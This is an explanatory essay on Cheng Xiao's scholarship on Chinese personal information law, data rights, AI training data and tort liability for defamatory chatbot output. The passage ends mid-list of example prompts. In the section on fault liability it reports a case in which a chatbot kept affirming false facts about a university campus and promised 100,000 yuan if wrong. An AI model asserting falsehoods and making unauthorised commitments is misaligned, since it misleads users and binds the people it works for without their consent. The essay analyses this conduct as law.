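# Cheng Xiao on personal information law and civil liability for generative AI

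## Cheng Xiao's career and the Chinese law he works with

Cheng Xiao (程啸) is a professor of civil law at Tsinghua University in Beijing. Civil law here means the law between private parties, including property, contract and tort (the law on when one person must compensate another for harm). Cheng wrote mainly about property and tort for nearly two decades, then turned to personal information and, most recently, to the harm artificial intelligence can cause. In the newer work he asks what people can demand of a company that holds data about them, and whether the company behind a chatbot must pay when the chatbot produces a damaging falsehood.

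### Career and writings

Cheng Xiao's English profile at Tsinghua University Law School, *CHENG Xiao* (2020), lists a first degree from China Youth University for Political Sciences (1997) and a master's (2000) and doctorate (2003) from Renmin University. He served on the committee drafting China's Property Law from January 2003 to April 2006, and on the committee drafting the Tort Liability Law from September 2006 to January 2010. The Civil Code, China's code of private law, has since replaced both statutes.

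He also went to Germany twice. While he was on the tort committee, a German Chancellor Fellowship from the Alexander von Humboldt Foundation paid for fifteen months at the European Legal Studies Institute in Osnabrück in 2008 and 2009. After the committee's work had ended, he spent the summer of 2012 at the Free University of Berlin. He still uses German law in his arguments. In his 2026 article on defamation, for example, he quotes a German tort textbook when he separates statements of fact from value judgements.

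In December 2015 he became deputy chief justice of the People's Court of Huairou, a district of Beijing, and his profile still listed the post in December 2020. In May 2026, Tsinghua University Law School's faculty list, *Professors*, gave his title only as professor, while it marked some colleagues as dean or vice dean.

Five of the nine monographs on Cheng's 2020 profile concern property and security for debts, from a book on mortgage law in 2002 to one on secured property rights in 2017. The other four are on tort, including a general treatise, *Law of Tort Liability*, which reached its second edition in 2015. The profile lists no work on data, but by then Cheng already had a major grant (18ZDA146) from the National Social Science Fund, the state's main funder of research in law and the humanities, to study the protection of personal data and a system of data rights for the age of big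 data.

Cheng published two articles from that grant in 2020, around the time China adopted the Civil Code. In *我国《民法典》个人信息保护制度的创新与发展* ("Innovations and developments in the Civil Code's system of personal information protection"), Cheng (2020) identified five advances in the new code. The first he listed was that the code treats a person's interest in their personal information as a personality interest, a classification that underlies much of his later theory. In *论我国民法典中的个人信息合理使用制度* ("On the reasonable use of personal information in the Civil Code"), Cheng (2020) examined when others may still use such information. He divided these situations into use for the public interest, use that protects the person concerned, and reasonable handling of information that is already lawfully public.

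Cheng's books also moved from tort law to personality rights and data. He published a third edition of his tort treatise in 2021 and a study of personality rights, 人格权研究, in 2022. By 2024 he had also published a commentary on the Personal Information Protection Law, 个人信息保护法理解与适用, and a book on data rights and data trading, 数据权益与数据交易. In *论个人数据经济利益的归属与法律保护* ("On who owns the economic interests in personal data, and their legal protection"), Cheng (2024) argued that individuals have a claim to the monetary value of their data.

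His current grant from the same fund, a key project numbered 25AFX006, is on tort liability for artificial intelligence. One article from the project is Cheng (2026), *论生成式人工智能侵害名誉权的侵权责任* ("On tort liability where generative AI infringes the right to reputation"), published in March 2026. Chinese scholars had written a good deal about liability for generative AI, but Cheng had found no work devoted to reputation. The article covers only whose act the output is, when the output damages a reputation, and when the company is at fault. Cheng left causation and damage for another article.

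Cheng approaches AI as a tort lawyer, and he tries to apply existing doctrine before calling for new rules. In 2006 he published on the development of fault liability in modern society, and in 2015 on tort cases in which a third party's act contributes to the harm. Both issues also arise with chatbots, whose output depends partly on what the user types.

### The Civil Code, the PIPL and the Interim Measures

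In *China's Emerging Legal Regime for Privacy and Personal Information Protection*, Peng, Shao and Zheng (2023) describe the Constitution as the foundation of Chinese law on privacy and personal information, with the Civil Code and the Personal Information Protection Law (PIPL) carrying out its requirements. The Interim Measures, which are government rules on generative AI, rank below both statutes.

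The National People's Congress, China's legislature, adopted the Civil Code on 28 May 2020, and it took effect at the start of 2021. The code is the general law for dealings between private parties. Two of its seven books matter most here. The book on personality rights contains a chapter on privacy and personal information. Xu (2020), in *The Civil Code and the Private Law Protection of Personal Information*, counted that chapter among the code's highlights. The book on tort liability sets out when a victim can obtain compensation and includes the notice and knowledge rules, Articles 1195 to 1197. Under these rules, a platform is liable for what its users do only if it fails to act after a complaint, or if it knew or should have known of the wrong.

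The PIPL is narrower and far more detailed. The legislature's Standing Committee adopted it on 20 August 2021, and it came into force on 1 November that year. Wang Liming, a civil lawyer who has written several books with Cheng, outlines the law in his lecture slides, *个人信息保护法的亮点与适用* ("Highlights and application of the PIPL"). It covers information relating to an identified or identifiable person, but not anonymised information. Its duties fall on the "processor", the company, individual or state body that decides why and how to handle the information. A processor needs the person's informed consent or one of the other grounds listed in the statute, such as a contract that cannot be performed without the data. Individuals can ask to see, copy, correct or delete what a processor holds about them, and can sue if it refuses.

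The Civil Code and the PIPL are both laws in the strict sense, made by the national legislature or its Standing Committee. Where they overlap, Wang Liming treats the PIPL's private-law rules as special law and the Civil Code as general law, so the PIPL's rules apply first and the code fills any gaps. Cheng also works from the private-law side, while Wang Qinghua (2022), in *个人信息权的体系化解释* ("A systematic interpretation of the right to personal information"), sees in the PIPL a new kind of public-law right, backed by the state's own duty to protect people's information.

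The Interim Measures rank lower. The Cyberspace Administration of China and six other government bodies issued them in 2023, and they belong to the class of departmental rules (规章), below both the legislature's statutes and the State Council's administrative regulations. They apply to services that use generative AI to offer text, images, audio or video to the public in mainland China. Most of their duties fall on the "provider", the organisation or person offering the service, whether or not it built the model and even if it offers the service only through a programming interface. As Cheng sets them out, providers must:

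- avoid generating false and harmful information, and respect other people's reputation and other personality rights (Article 4);
- take effective steps to make training data more truthful, accurate and diverse (Article 7);
- write clear rules for the people who label training data, and check samples of their work (Article 8);
- stop generating and transmitting unlawful content once they find it, correct the model, for instance by further training, and report to the authorities (Article 14).

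These rules set duties for companies, but a victim seeking compensation must still base the claim on a statute, normally the Civil Code or the PIPL. Cheng turns to the Interim Measures at a later step, using a breach of such duties to show that a provider was negligent.

### Personality rights

A personality right is a civil right that protects an aspect of the person, such as their name, likeness, reputation or privacy. The idea is familiar to European lawyers, while common-law countries protect the same interests through separate wrongs such as defamation and misuse of private information. Chinese lawyers class personality rights as absolute, meaning that they hold against everyone, whereas a contractual right holds only against the other party to the contract.

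Article 1024 of the Civil Code, for example, defines reputation as society's assessment of a person's character, standing, abilities and credit. The right to reputation therefore protects what other people think of the victim, so hurt feelings alone are not enough to violate it.

It is harder to say whether personal information is the object of a full right. The code provides that the law protects personal information but does not use the phrase "right to personal information", so Cheng and others write of personal information *interests* (个人信息权益). The choice of word caused a long dispute among Chinese lawyers. In *个人信息保护的法律定位* ("The legal position of personal information protection"), Zhou (2020) blamed lawmakers for forcing together personality rights and data protection, which he considers fundamentally different institutions, whereas Cheng accepts the pairing and builds on it.

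The classification matters in practice because, as Cheng explains, Article 995 of the Civil Code lets the holder of a personality right demand that an infringement stop, or that someone remove a danger to the right, without proving fault or even damage. If a chatbot keeps repeating a false accusation about someone, that person can ask for the repetition to end, no matter how careful the company has been. Whether the person can also get compensation depends on the basis of liability.

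### Fault, presumed fault and no-fault liability

A recent Chinese case shows these differences. According to *AI“承诺”生成内容有误将赔偿* (2026) ("AI 'promises' to pay if its output is wrong"), a report in a Zhejiang legal newspaper, a user named Liang asked a chatbot in June 2025 about applying to a university. The chatbot gave inaccurate information about one of the university's campuses. When Liang objected, its replies still affirmed that the campus existed and offered 100,000 yuan if this was wrong. After Liang pasted in the university's admissions information, the chatbot generated a reply that acknowledged the error and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court.

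Liang sued for 9,999 yuan. The company argued that the chatbot's promise was not a declaration of the company's will, that it had taken proper care, and that Liang had suffered no actual loss. The court sided with the company on the promise. It held that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot act as a company's messenger, agent or representative, so the offer of 100,000 yuan was not binding.

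Without the promise, only a tort claim for a wrong answer remains. That claim would have some substance if Liang had spent 500 yuan on a train ticket to visit the campus.

Under **fault liability**, Liang must prove that the wrong answer led to the purchase and that the company was careless, for example because it had left out a safeguard that its competitors use. The company holds most of the evidence about whether it was careless, and if the court cannot tell, Liang loses.

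Under **presumed fault**, Liang still has to prove the loss and its cause, but the company must show that it took proper care, perhaps with its test records or its logs of earlier complaints. If the court is still unsure whether it did, the company has to compensate Liang.

Under **no-fault liability**, the company's records are irrelevant, and it owes the 500 yuan even if nobody could have built a better chatbot. Liang must still prove the loss and its cause, so the company's third argument, that there was no loss, would defeat the claim for damages on any of the three bases.

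Tort liability in China requires fault by default, under Article 1165(1) of the Civil Code. Presumed fault and no-fault liability apply only where a statute provides for them, as the code does in making the producer of a defective product liable without fault. Article 69 of the PIPL presumes fault. When the handling of personal information infringes someone's interests in it and causes damage, the processor must compensate unless it can prove that it was not at fault. Wang Liming says this is meant to ease the victim's burden of proof. The same article bases compensation on the victim's loss or the processor's gain. If both are hard to establish, the amount depends on the circumstances.

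Article 69 would not help Liang, because a false statement about a campus is not information about a person. The answer would be less clear if the chatbot had made a false statement about Liang. Zhu (2026) argues in *论人工智能生成错误个人信息的侵权责任* ("On tort liability for incorrect personal information generated by AI") for presumed fault where the infringer is a personal information processor, and for ordinary fault in other cases. Cheng applies ordinary fault when the claim is for damage to reputation. A false sentence about a named person can support both a personal information claim and a reputation claim, so the choice between them may determine whether the claimant has to prove fault.

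### What scholarly opinion counts for

Cheng, Zhu and the two Wangs are all arguing about how to read the law, and no court has to follow any of them. Chinese judges decide cases on statutes and on the Supreme People's Court's official interpretations. Academic commentary can still persuade judges, and the Supreme People's Court's 2018 guidance on the reasoning of judgments allows them to support their reasons with generally accepted academic opinion, provided the decision itself rests on law.

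Scholars also try to shape future statutes by writing their own drafts, which have no official authority. Zhang and Ge's *Personal Information Protection Law (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2019) is a complete bill, written as a reference for the legislature two years before the PIPL. Zhang Linghan led the expert group that wrote a scholars' draft of an AI law in 2024, according to her faculty page at China University of Political Science and Law (2022, since updated).

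It is hard to measure how much such efforts achieve, and the history of personal information in the Civil Code supports two accounts. According to Wang Qinghua, the code eventually absorbed the view of the scholars who wanted private-law protection. According to Zhou, the scholars had prepared the arguments, but it took a public scandal to move the drafters. Civil lawyers had long urged the legislature to protect personal information, yet the first draft of the code's general part, in June 2016, contained no provision on it. That August, a school-leaver named Xu Yuyu died after fraudsters with access to her leaked data took her tuition money. The second draft, in November, included a clause on personal information.

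The evidence of Cheng's own influence is limited. He sat on the drafting committees for the Property Law and the Tort Liability Law, but that doesn't show that any particular provision is his work. He also quotes a judgment in a copyright case from a Hangzhou court, which, like him, assessed a provider's care against the technology of the time. The judgment has a 2024 case number and Cheng's article appeared in 2026, so the court cannot have taken the idea from the article.

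## Who holds the rights in personal data, and what follows for AI training and automated decisions

Cheng argues that the rights in personal data begin with the person the data describe, and that this person's rights limit any rights a company may have. He has written on the question since 2018, when the journal 中国社会科学 published his 论大数据时代的个人数据权利 ("On personal data rights in the era of big data"). China adopted its Civil Code two years later, and Cheng could then argue from the text of a statute.

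### What the Civil Code gives the individual

Cheng explained in 2020 that the drafters of the code avoided the term "right to personal information" because some scholars, practitioners and government departments feared that such a right would be too absolute and would stop information from circulating. He thought the fear was mistaken. No country lets people control their information the way an owner controls a house, and the preamble of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) states that the right is not absolute. He still called the drafters' choice wise, because he thought the name matters much less than the powers a person has and the remedies that protect them.

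Cheng read the code as creating a civil interest in personal information, even when a government department handles the information. He inferred that this is not a property interest because the code places it in the book on personality rights. It is also separate from privacy, though the two overlap where information is private.

Cheng defines private information as facts that a person does not want others to know and that have no bearing on the public interest. It can include discreditable facts, such as a husband's affair, for which he cites a 2008 Beijing judgment. A name is not private information, because people need others to know it. The code applies its privacy rules first to private information. Cheng concludes that a company needs the person's explicit consent to the particular use, that a guardian cannot give this consent on the person's behalf, and that only a statute can permit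 the use without it. For other information, he says, agreeing to an app's privacy policy may be enough, and an administrative regulation can also permit the use.

The individual's interest includes the power to consent to the use of personal information, see and copy it, correct it, and have it deleted. Cheng argued that the power to copy already implied a power to move data to a competing service, since an electronic copy is pointless if no other system can read it. Chinese lawyers disagreed about this in 2020. The PIPL settled this a year later by granting the right in Article 45, on conditions that the Cyberspace Administration sets.

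Cheng saw no need for a separate "right to be forgotten". In a case he discussed, Ren Jiayu wanted the search engine Baidu to stop linking his name to a former business partner with a poor reputation. The Beijing court refused, because their work together was recent and prospective students had reason to know about it. Cheng agreed that Ren had no legitimate interest in removing information that was true, lawfully public and harmless to his dignity.

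### The economic interest

If the interest belongs to the person and is not property, it is unclear who should receive the money made from personal data. The question became pressing in December 2022, when the Communist Party's Central Committee and the State Council called for a system of data property rights. In *产权结构性分置下的数据权利配置* ("Allocating data rights under a structural separation of property rights"), Zhang Xinbao (2023) proposed that the individual keep the personality interest and that the property interest go to the processor that put labour into the data.

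Cheng rejected that division in his 2024 article in 中国法学. According to its abstract, personal information and personal data are two sides of one object, and a single interest covers both their moral and their economic value. Lawyers call this the monistic model of personality rights. The right to one's likeness works the same way, since it lets an actor both stop a humiliating use of her photograph and charge for its use in an advertisement. Cheng therefore sees no need for a separate ownership right in personal data, and no reason to give all of the data's economic value to the processor.

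Cheng Xiao's 2020 and 2024 articles both treat the interest in personal information as a personality interest, but his view of it developed. In 2020 he contrasted it with property, while accepting that people could license others to use information that was not private. By 2024 he had placed the economic value of personal information within the personality interest itself. The 2020 article also discussed consent under the heading of licensing, but the 2024 abstract treats consent and licence as different in nature and legal effect, each suited to different kinds of data transaction.

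The difference between consent and a licence could matter under Chinese legislation. Under the PIPL, consent makes it lawful to handle a person's information, and the person can withdraw that consent. A licence under Article 993 of the Civil Code is usually a bargain with a price and obligations on both sides. Someone who ticks a box to open an account has consented to certain uses, but it is much harder to say that she has made such a bargain.

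### A user's posts, a platform and a model developer

Suppose Lin has used a social platform for five years. Her restaurant reviews are public, but only a few dozen friends can see her other posts, some of which are about an illness. The platform sells all the reviews and posts to a company training a language model.

Lin's claim is strongest for the posts about her illness. These are private information, so under Cheng's 2020 reading the platform needed her explicit consent to this use. The PIPL also requires separate consent before one processor passes personal information to another. The platform cannot rely on the privacy policy she accepted when she joined if that policy covered only running the service, because Cheng treats a change of purpose as exceeding the original consent. She can demand that both companies stop using the posts and delete them. Her claim is harder to make for the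 reviews, which are public, because the law allows some use of public information without consent.

Lin may also be able to claim part of the price, but this is less certain. Under the 2024 theory, she has an economic interest in the posts, but if she never granted a licence, there is no agreed fee to collect. A price would also be hard to set, because one person's reviews add almost nothing measurable to a very large training set.

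The platform has a claim of its own, mainly against outsiders. Existing property, contract, intellectual property and competition law only partly protects the data that companies produce and process, so Cheng (2024), in *On Enterprise Data Rights Theory*, proposed a new type of property right for companies in such data. Wang Liming (2023), in *数据何以确权* ("How to establish rights in data"), wrote that a right of this kind might include the powers to hold, use, profit from and dispose of the data, and to stop others from interfering. With such a right, the platform could act against a rival that copied Lin's reviews in bulk. It could not use the right to defeat Lin's own demands, because Wang puts the interests of the person the data come from first, and Cheng holds that personal information interests constrain the company's property right.

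No national statute yet gives companies this right. Zhang Anyi (2026), in *企业数据权独立成权的逻辑证成与制度设计* ("The case for an independent enterprise data right, and its design"), attributes the lack of progress to continuing disagreement among scholars and courts over what the right is.

The developer can enforce its contract with the platform, and may get its money back if the platform promised that it was free to sell the data. That contract does not bind Lin. Once the developer decides how to use her posts, it is a processor with its own duties towards her. It might still acquire rights against third parties in what it makes from the posts. Zhang Anyi would give a data right to anyone whose processing creates new value or a new form of data, which could include a cleaned and labelled training set.

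### The objection from public law and social risk

Other scholars disagree with Cheng's starting point. Gao Fuping (2018), in *个人信息保护：从个人控制到社会控制* ("Personal information protection: from individual control to social control"), argued that information about a person also concerns other people and society, so the law should not be based on individual control. Zhou (2020) went further and called control over personal information a new public-law right.

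Zhou's main argument is that a personality right imposes a duty on everyone, yet it would be absurd to require consent for the impressions people constantly form of each other. Data protection law was a response to computers, and it regulates organisations that process information on a large scale. He also found the code's classification incoherent, because names and likenesses are personal information and enjoy full rights, while biometric data, which identify a person better than a name does, receive only a protected "interest". Finally, he considered private lawsuits a weak remedy, since victims can rarely prove damage, whereas a regulator can punish a breach that has harmed nobody.

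The PIPL gave the public-law camp more arguments. Wang Qinghua points out that the legislature added wording to Article 1 in the third draft that bases the law on the Constitution. He also stresses the inequality between platforms and their users, since platforms can gather and analyse far more information and have far more social influence.

Mei Xiaying (2022), in *社会风险控制抑或个人权益保护* ("Social risk control or protection of individual interests"), argues that non-private information needed no legal protection before computers, and that the law exists to control the new risks databases created, including fraud, manipulation and discrimination. On this account, a user who clicks "agree" accepts a risk but authorises nothing in the private-law sense, and most of the danger lies in what the company does afterwards.

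In 2020 Cheng had answered an earlier article by Zhou, arguing that even public-law rules on personal information ultimately serve to protect people and their property. He thought some scholars saw a public-law right only because administrative statutes had come first. He conceded that few users read privacy policies and that many must either agree or leave. But he insisted that without a consent rule people would lose all control over their information. The rule, he argued, also gives regulators a basis for supervision and courts something definite to check. A company acted unlawfully if it did not properly inform the user and obtain consent, unless a statute excused it.

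Cheng accepts public enforcement. Wang Qinghua cites a 2019 article in which Cheng called for using public and private law together, so the dispute is over which should be the foundation. Cheng's weakest claim here is that the processor and the individual are always equals in civil law, even when the processor is a state body. As Wang notes, a person who sues a state body over its handling of information brings an administrative case, not a civil one.

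But Mei admits that the risk theory does not explain the right to move one's data to another service, and that individuals may have some special new kind of interest in their data. The PIPL exempts individuals who handle information for personal or household affairs, which answers part of Zhou's argument about everyday impressions.

If the law only controls risk, a regulator might fine the platform for selling Lin's posts, but that theory would not entitle her to part of the price.

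### Personal information in training data

A developer in China needs a legal ground for every use of personal information in training. Article 13 of the PIPL lists seven:

- the individual's consent;
- necessity for a contract with the individual, or for managing staff under lawful workplace rules or a collective agreement;
- necessity for a legal duty;
- a public health emergency, or an emergency threatening someone's life, health or property;
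- news reporting and similar scrutiny in the public interest, within reasonable limits;
- reasonable use of information that is already lawfully public;
- other situations laid down in laws or administrative regulations.

Few of these grounds suit a company that collects text from millions of websites. It cannot ask every person mentioned, and it has no contract with most of them. European law has a more flexible ground that lets a company weigh its "legitimate interests" against the individual's, but the PIPL has no general equivalent. Mei, who considers the Chinese list too narrow, would add purposes such as scientific research and statistics. As the law stands, the developer has to rely mostly on the ground for public information.

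Under Article 27, a processor may use, within a reasonable scope, information that people have published themselves or that has otherwise lawfully become public. It must stop if the individual clearly refuses, and it needs consent if the use would have a major effect on the individual's rights and interests.

The Civil Code already had a similar rule, which Cheng interpreted in 2020, before chatbots were widely used. He supported free use in principle because it helps information circulate, but he read "public" strictly. Leaked information is not legally public even if anyone can find it, and neither is a post that only a small circle of friends can see, such as one on WeChat Moments. The developer therefore could not treat Lin's posts to her friends as public, though it could try to defend its use of her reviews.

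That defence would depend on whether the use was reasonable. The developer could say that it wants patterns of language and has no interest in Lin. She could reply that she wrote for people choosing a restaurant, that the model might repeat details about her, and that she can't refuse a use she has never heard of. Article 27 does not settle this dispute. Cheng gives a narrower example of a use that harms a major interest, in which someone compiles public information into a profile and the person then suffers racial or sexual discrimination when buying goods or services. A model that assembled scattered facts about Lin for a shop or landlord would come much closer to that example than one that had only learned grammar from her reviews.

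The Interim Measures add little flexibility. Article 7 requires providers to use training data from lawful sources. If the data include personal information, providers also need consent or another ground set out in a law or administrative regulation. In practice, this means developers still need a ground under Article 13 of the PIPL.

*A Normative Framework for Personal Information Utilization in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes relaxing these rules to support innovation. It would define more clearly when developers may use public information, and vary the consent requirement by type and level. It would also replace the absolute standard of anonymisation with a relative one. The PIPL now stops applying only when information can no longer identify anyone and nobody can reverse the process. A relative standard would typically depend on whether the company holding the data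 could realistically identify the person. In return, the proposal includes workable ways to obtain, correct and erase information, clearer liability rules, and model cards, which are short public descriptions of a model.

Of these changes, individuals would lose the most from relative anonymisation under Cheng's theory. Under a wider rule on public information, Lin would still have an interest in her reviews and a power to refuse. If the reviews no longer counted as personal information in the developer's hands, she would lose both, along with any economic claim against the developer. Removing her name may not justify that, since five years of reviews can reveal where someone lives and works.

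Ye Xiongbiao (2025), in *生成式人工智能背景下的个人信息保护* ("Personal information protection in the context of generative AI"), also finds the existing rules hard to apply, but wants a stricter regime. Ye would use the state's coercive power to control how designers, developers and providers of generative AI process data, mainly to prevent risks. This control would not depend on Lin discovering that a developer had used her posts.

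### Automated decisions

Article 24 of the PIPL applies when a computer program analyses personal information, such as someone's habits, finances, health or credit, and makes a decision on that basis. The processor must make such decisions transparent and their results fair, and may not impose unreasonable differences in price or other terms. A travel site would probably break this rule if it charged one customer more than others for the same room because its records showed that she never compares prices. An openly advertised student discount is much easier to justify.

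For marketing and personalised recommendations, the company must also offer an option that does not target personal characteristics, or give people an easy way to refuse. A shopping app can comply by letting Lin switch off recommendations based on her purchases.

The strongest protection covers decisions with a major effect on a person's rights and interests, such as refusing a loan. Lin can ask the lender to explain the decision, and can refuse it if it was made solely by automated means. The GDPR goes further in principle, because it prohibits such decisions unless an exception applies, while the Chinese rule requires the individual to object. Article 24 does not define a major effect or specify how detailed the explanation must be. It also does not specify whether a decision is still solely automated if a clerk approves every result without looking at it.

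If a bank uses a language model to sort loan applications, the bank is normally the processor, so applicants should turn to the bank, not to the company that built the model.

The article contains elements of both theories of data protection. The duty of fairness applies even if nobody complains, which fits a law that controls social risk. The rights to an explanation and to refuse belong to the individual, which fits better with a theory of personal interests.

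In 2020, a year before the legislature adopted Article 24, Cheng explained that people need a right to correct their information because wrong data can lead to a wrong credit assessment, including an automated one, and so harm their civil interests. If a bank refuses Lin a loan because its records show a debt she never had, an explanation under Article 24 could reveal the mistake, and she could then demand a correction. Cheng would expect her to provide evidence of the error, and to go to court only if the bank refused the correction without good reason.

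## Whether AI output is the provider's own act

In his 2026 article on reputation, Cheng attributes a chatbot's false answer to the provider. This attribution is less obvious than in the case of a bank whose software refuses a loan, where the refusal is clearly the bank's act. With a chatbot, the user chose the question, the model generated the answer, and the provider may never have seen either. Cheng then asks whether anyone other than the victim learned of the answer, and whether it was the kind of statement that can damage a reputation.

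### Why the AI system is not the wrongdoer

Some lawyers would hold the AI system itself responsible. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that, in the long run, the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become "electronic persons" required to make good any damage they caused. On that view, a chatbot's output might be its own speech rather than the company's.

Cheng argues that an AI system fits neither of the two kinds of person that civil law already recognises. It cannot have the standing of a human being because it is still far from having the broad understanding that people have. Nor can it be a legal person like a company, because it owns no property from which to pay compensation and has no means of forming and declaring a will. As long as people build AI systems, or at least decide to use them, the law has to attribute what the systems do to a human being or an organisation.

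As AI improves, the argument from capability gets weaker, but the argument from property doesn't. The property argument is partly circular, though, since an AI system owns nothing because the law does not let it. A legislature could set up a fund for each system, much as shareholders put capital into a company. It would then have to explain why victims should be limited to that fund when the provider earning money from the service could pay.

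### The notice and knowledge rules

Suppose a user of an online forum falsely posts that an actor named Li was punished for tax evasion. The user has wronged Li, but the forum may owe Li nothing. If the forum delays after Li complains, the notice rule (Articles 1195 and 1196) makes it liable together with the user, but only for the harm added by the delay. If the forum knew or should have known of the wrong and did nothing, the knowledge rule (Article 1197) makes it liable together with the user without that limit. The legislature drew on American law for these rules, which spare platforms from checking everything their users upload.

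Now suppose a chatbot makes the same accusation in answers to 500 people before Li hears of it, and the company blocks the answer on the day he complains. If the notice rule applies, the company owes nothing for the 500 answers, unless it should have known about them earlier. If the answers are the company's own acts, it has to compensate Li for them whenever it was at fault.

Cheng takes the second view. He accepts that a chatbot company is a "network service provider", the term these articles use, unless it installs the system on a local network for internal use only. But he argues that the notice and knowledge rules apply only to technical services, which transmit, store or link to material that users supply, so a company that supplies the content itself cannot rely on them.

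Zhou Xuefeng had reached the same conclusion in 2023, arguing that the user of a large language model neither creates nor publishes the answer. Xu Wei disagreed that year. According to Cheng, Xu argued that a chatbot company controls its output less than an ordinary content provider does, and that Chinese legislation has hardly any rules on content providers' liability, so treating the company as a content provider would disrupt existing law unnecessarily. Xu Wei (2025) still gives notice a central role in *论生成式人工智能服务提供者侵权损害赔偿* ("On tort damages for generative AI service providers"). He would not normally let victims recover the cost of their first notice, because he thinks the provider is often not at fault until it receives that notice.

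Yang Xianbin (2024) takes a middle position in *生成式人工智能服务提供者间接侵权责任的承担与限制* ("Indirect tort liability of generative AI service providers and its limits"). He regards the provider as both a content producer and a platform manager. In his view, a provider that fails in its duty to check content should in principle bear only secondary liability, with a right to recover what it pays, but one that knew or should have known of the wrong should be jointly liable.

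### Control and legal duties

Cheng's first reason for attributing output to the provider is technical control. Developers choose the training data and have people label it, and careless or prejudiced labelling can build a risk of harm into the model. They also choose the algorithm and the training objectives, which determine the probabilities the model uses to compose its answers. The developer therefore influences every answer without intervening in any particular one.

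His second reason is that the law already requires providers to prevent false and harmful output. Besides the Interim Measures, he cites China's rules on "deep synthesis", which cover the AI techniques behind deepfakes. Providers of these services must check users' input and the service's output, by technical means or by hand, and keep a database of features for recognising unlawful content. The EU's AI Act similarly requires developers of general-purpose models to document their testing, and requires adversarial tests of models that pose systemic risks.

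The argument from control works best for a company that built its own model. A provider that connects its app to somebody else's model chose neither the data nor the algorithm. Cheng notes that the provider and the developer may be different companies, but most of his evidence of control concerns developers. He also concedes later that providers cannot fully determine what their systems generate, which is close to Xu Wei's objection. Legal duties do not settle whether output is the provider's own act either, because Chinese platforms must also police their users' posts, which remain the users' acts.

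The notice and knowledge rules provide a better argument for Cheng's conclusion. They make a platform liable together with a user who has committed a wrong, but someone who only asks whether Li evaded tax has done nothing wrong. If the company were just a conduit, nobody would be responsible for the first false answer. The rules fit much better when a user deliberately gets a chatbot to write a libel.

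Cheng does not think attribution makes the provider solely or fully liable. The user's conduct, a third party's conduct and the limits of current technology can all reduce or exclude the provider's liability at later stages.

A Beijing judgment supports the distinction between technical services and content. It is summarised in *涉人工智能典型案例* ("Typical cases involving artificial intelligence"), a set of eight case summaries that the Beijing Internet Court (2025) published in September 2025. Users of a bookkeeping app could create "AI companions", and many used a celebrity's name and photographs. The company sorted the companions, recommended them to other users, and let users train them with pictures and flirtatious lines. The court held that the company was no longer a neutral technical service, because its rules and algorithms had organised and encouraged the creation of the companions. The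 company was therefore liable as a content provider, even though users had uploaded the photographs. A chatbot company that generates the wording itself has a weaker claim to neutrality.

Courts have faced the same question in copyright cases. *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (Ma, Xu and Wu, 2026) discusses judgments from Guangdong, Zhejiang and Shanghai on whether the platform exemption covers AI services. In the Guangdong case, the Guangzhou Internet Court held in February 2024 that an AI platform infringed copyright by generating pictures of the superhero Ultraman at users' request. According to Xu Wei, the court awarded 10,000 yuan. Zhao reports in *China sets a judicial benchmark for AI disputes* that the Supreme People's Court issued national guidance in September 2026 on how courts should assess liability for harm caused by AI.

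American and European lawyers are debating a similar question. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act of 1996 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information provided by someone else. In Cheng's survey of the debate, Louis Shaheen would extend this immunity to chatbots because they recombine other people's text at a user's request. Eugene Volokh opposes this because the program composes the wording itself and immunity would leave the victim with nobody to sue. For Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley, immunity would depend on the design, so a tool that copies passages from websites would probably be immune, while a model that composes new text would not. According to Bloomberg Government's *Courts Navigating AI Defamation Opens Legal Risks for Companies* (2025), US courts are narrowing the immunity by distinguishing between hosting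 content and generating it. The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 exempts services from liability, on certain conditions, if they merely transmit, cache or host information. Some European scholars would treat certain chatbots as search engines, or as hosts of output that the user's prompt "provides". Others reply that a system that generates its own content is not a neutral intermediary, which is close to Cheng's own view.

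### Publication

Reputation depends on other people's opinions, so a falsehood seen only by the person it describes cannot damage that person's reputation. Cheng therefore requires publication, which in defamation law means communication to at least one person other than the victim. The number of people reached affects how serious the harm is.

In Cheng's example, Zhang asks a chatbot whether the actor Li has been punished for tax evasion, and it generates a false account of the punishment. The provider has published the falsehood to Zhang. Li may never find out, but if Zhang tells him, Li can sue. If Zhang repeats the story to others, he publishes it anew and is liable if he knew or should have known that it was false, or failed to take reasonable care to check it. The terms of use of DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, require users to verify output and label it as AI-generated before they pass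 it on.

If Li types in the same question and receives the same answer, Cheng normally finds no publication. Volokh would infer one, because a chatbot is open to the public and others have probably received the same falsehood. Cheng replies that users word their questions differently and that developers update the system, so one answer is poor evidence of what others have seen. He makes exceptions where there is evidence that someone else has learned of the falsehood, or where others are quite likely to obtain it, for instance because the claimant is a closely watched public figure. Li cannot create a publication by showing the answer to his friends, because he would then have intentionally caused the harm himself.

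The second exception may cover Li, since people often ask chatbots about well-known actors. The rule therefore matters mainly for private individuals, who will find it hard to prove what strangers have asked, although the provider may hold the evidence. Xu Wei notes that providers often keep records of conversations for some time, and that these could show how often a system generated the same content. He also suggests that courts deciding whether to compensate future harm ask technical experts how likely a falsehood is to recur. Such expert evidence would suit Cheng's second exception equally well.

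Xu Wei would require less proof. When discussing privacy, he treats output as public even if only one user has seen it, because anyone could have had the same conversation. That reasoning is more persuasive for privacy, where the danger is that a secret will get out, than for reputation, which is harmed only if someone thinks less of the victim.

If nobody else saw the answer, Li can still demand a correction under Article 46 of the PIPL. This remedy does not require publication, though Cheng mentions it for errors that do not harm a reputation, such as a wrong academic title.

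### Fact, opinion and fiction

A published statement must also be capable of lowering the victim's standing. Cheng reads Article 1025 of the Civil Code as distinguishing fact from opinion. Evidence can prove or disprove a factual statement, and one that is substantially true does not infringe the right to reputation, though it may breach privacy. An opinion cannot be true or false, and it is lawful if it is fair and avoids insulting language. To tell fact from opinion, a court should ask how an average, impartial reader without specialist knowledge could understand the words in context.

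Cheng thinks a chatbot's answers inevitably include opinions, even if they look purely factual. Human judgements enter when people label the training data and when they rate a model's answers so that the developer can train it to give the kind of answers the raters prefer. If Li asks about his latest film and gets a scathing assessment of his acting, the provider could defend it as fair comment.

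The user's request also affects whether the output is a statement of fact. Cheng borrows four prompts from Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, each of which might lead a chatbot to describe a crime by a man called Brian Lee:

1. The user asks what the chatbot can tell them about Brian Lee.
2. The user asks what crimes Brian Lee has committed.
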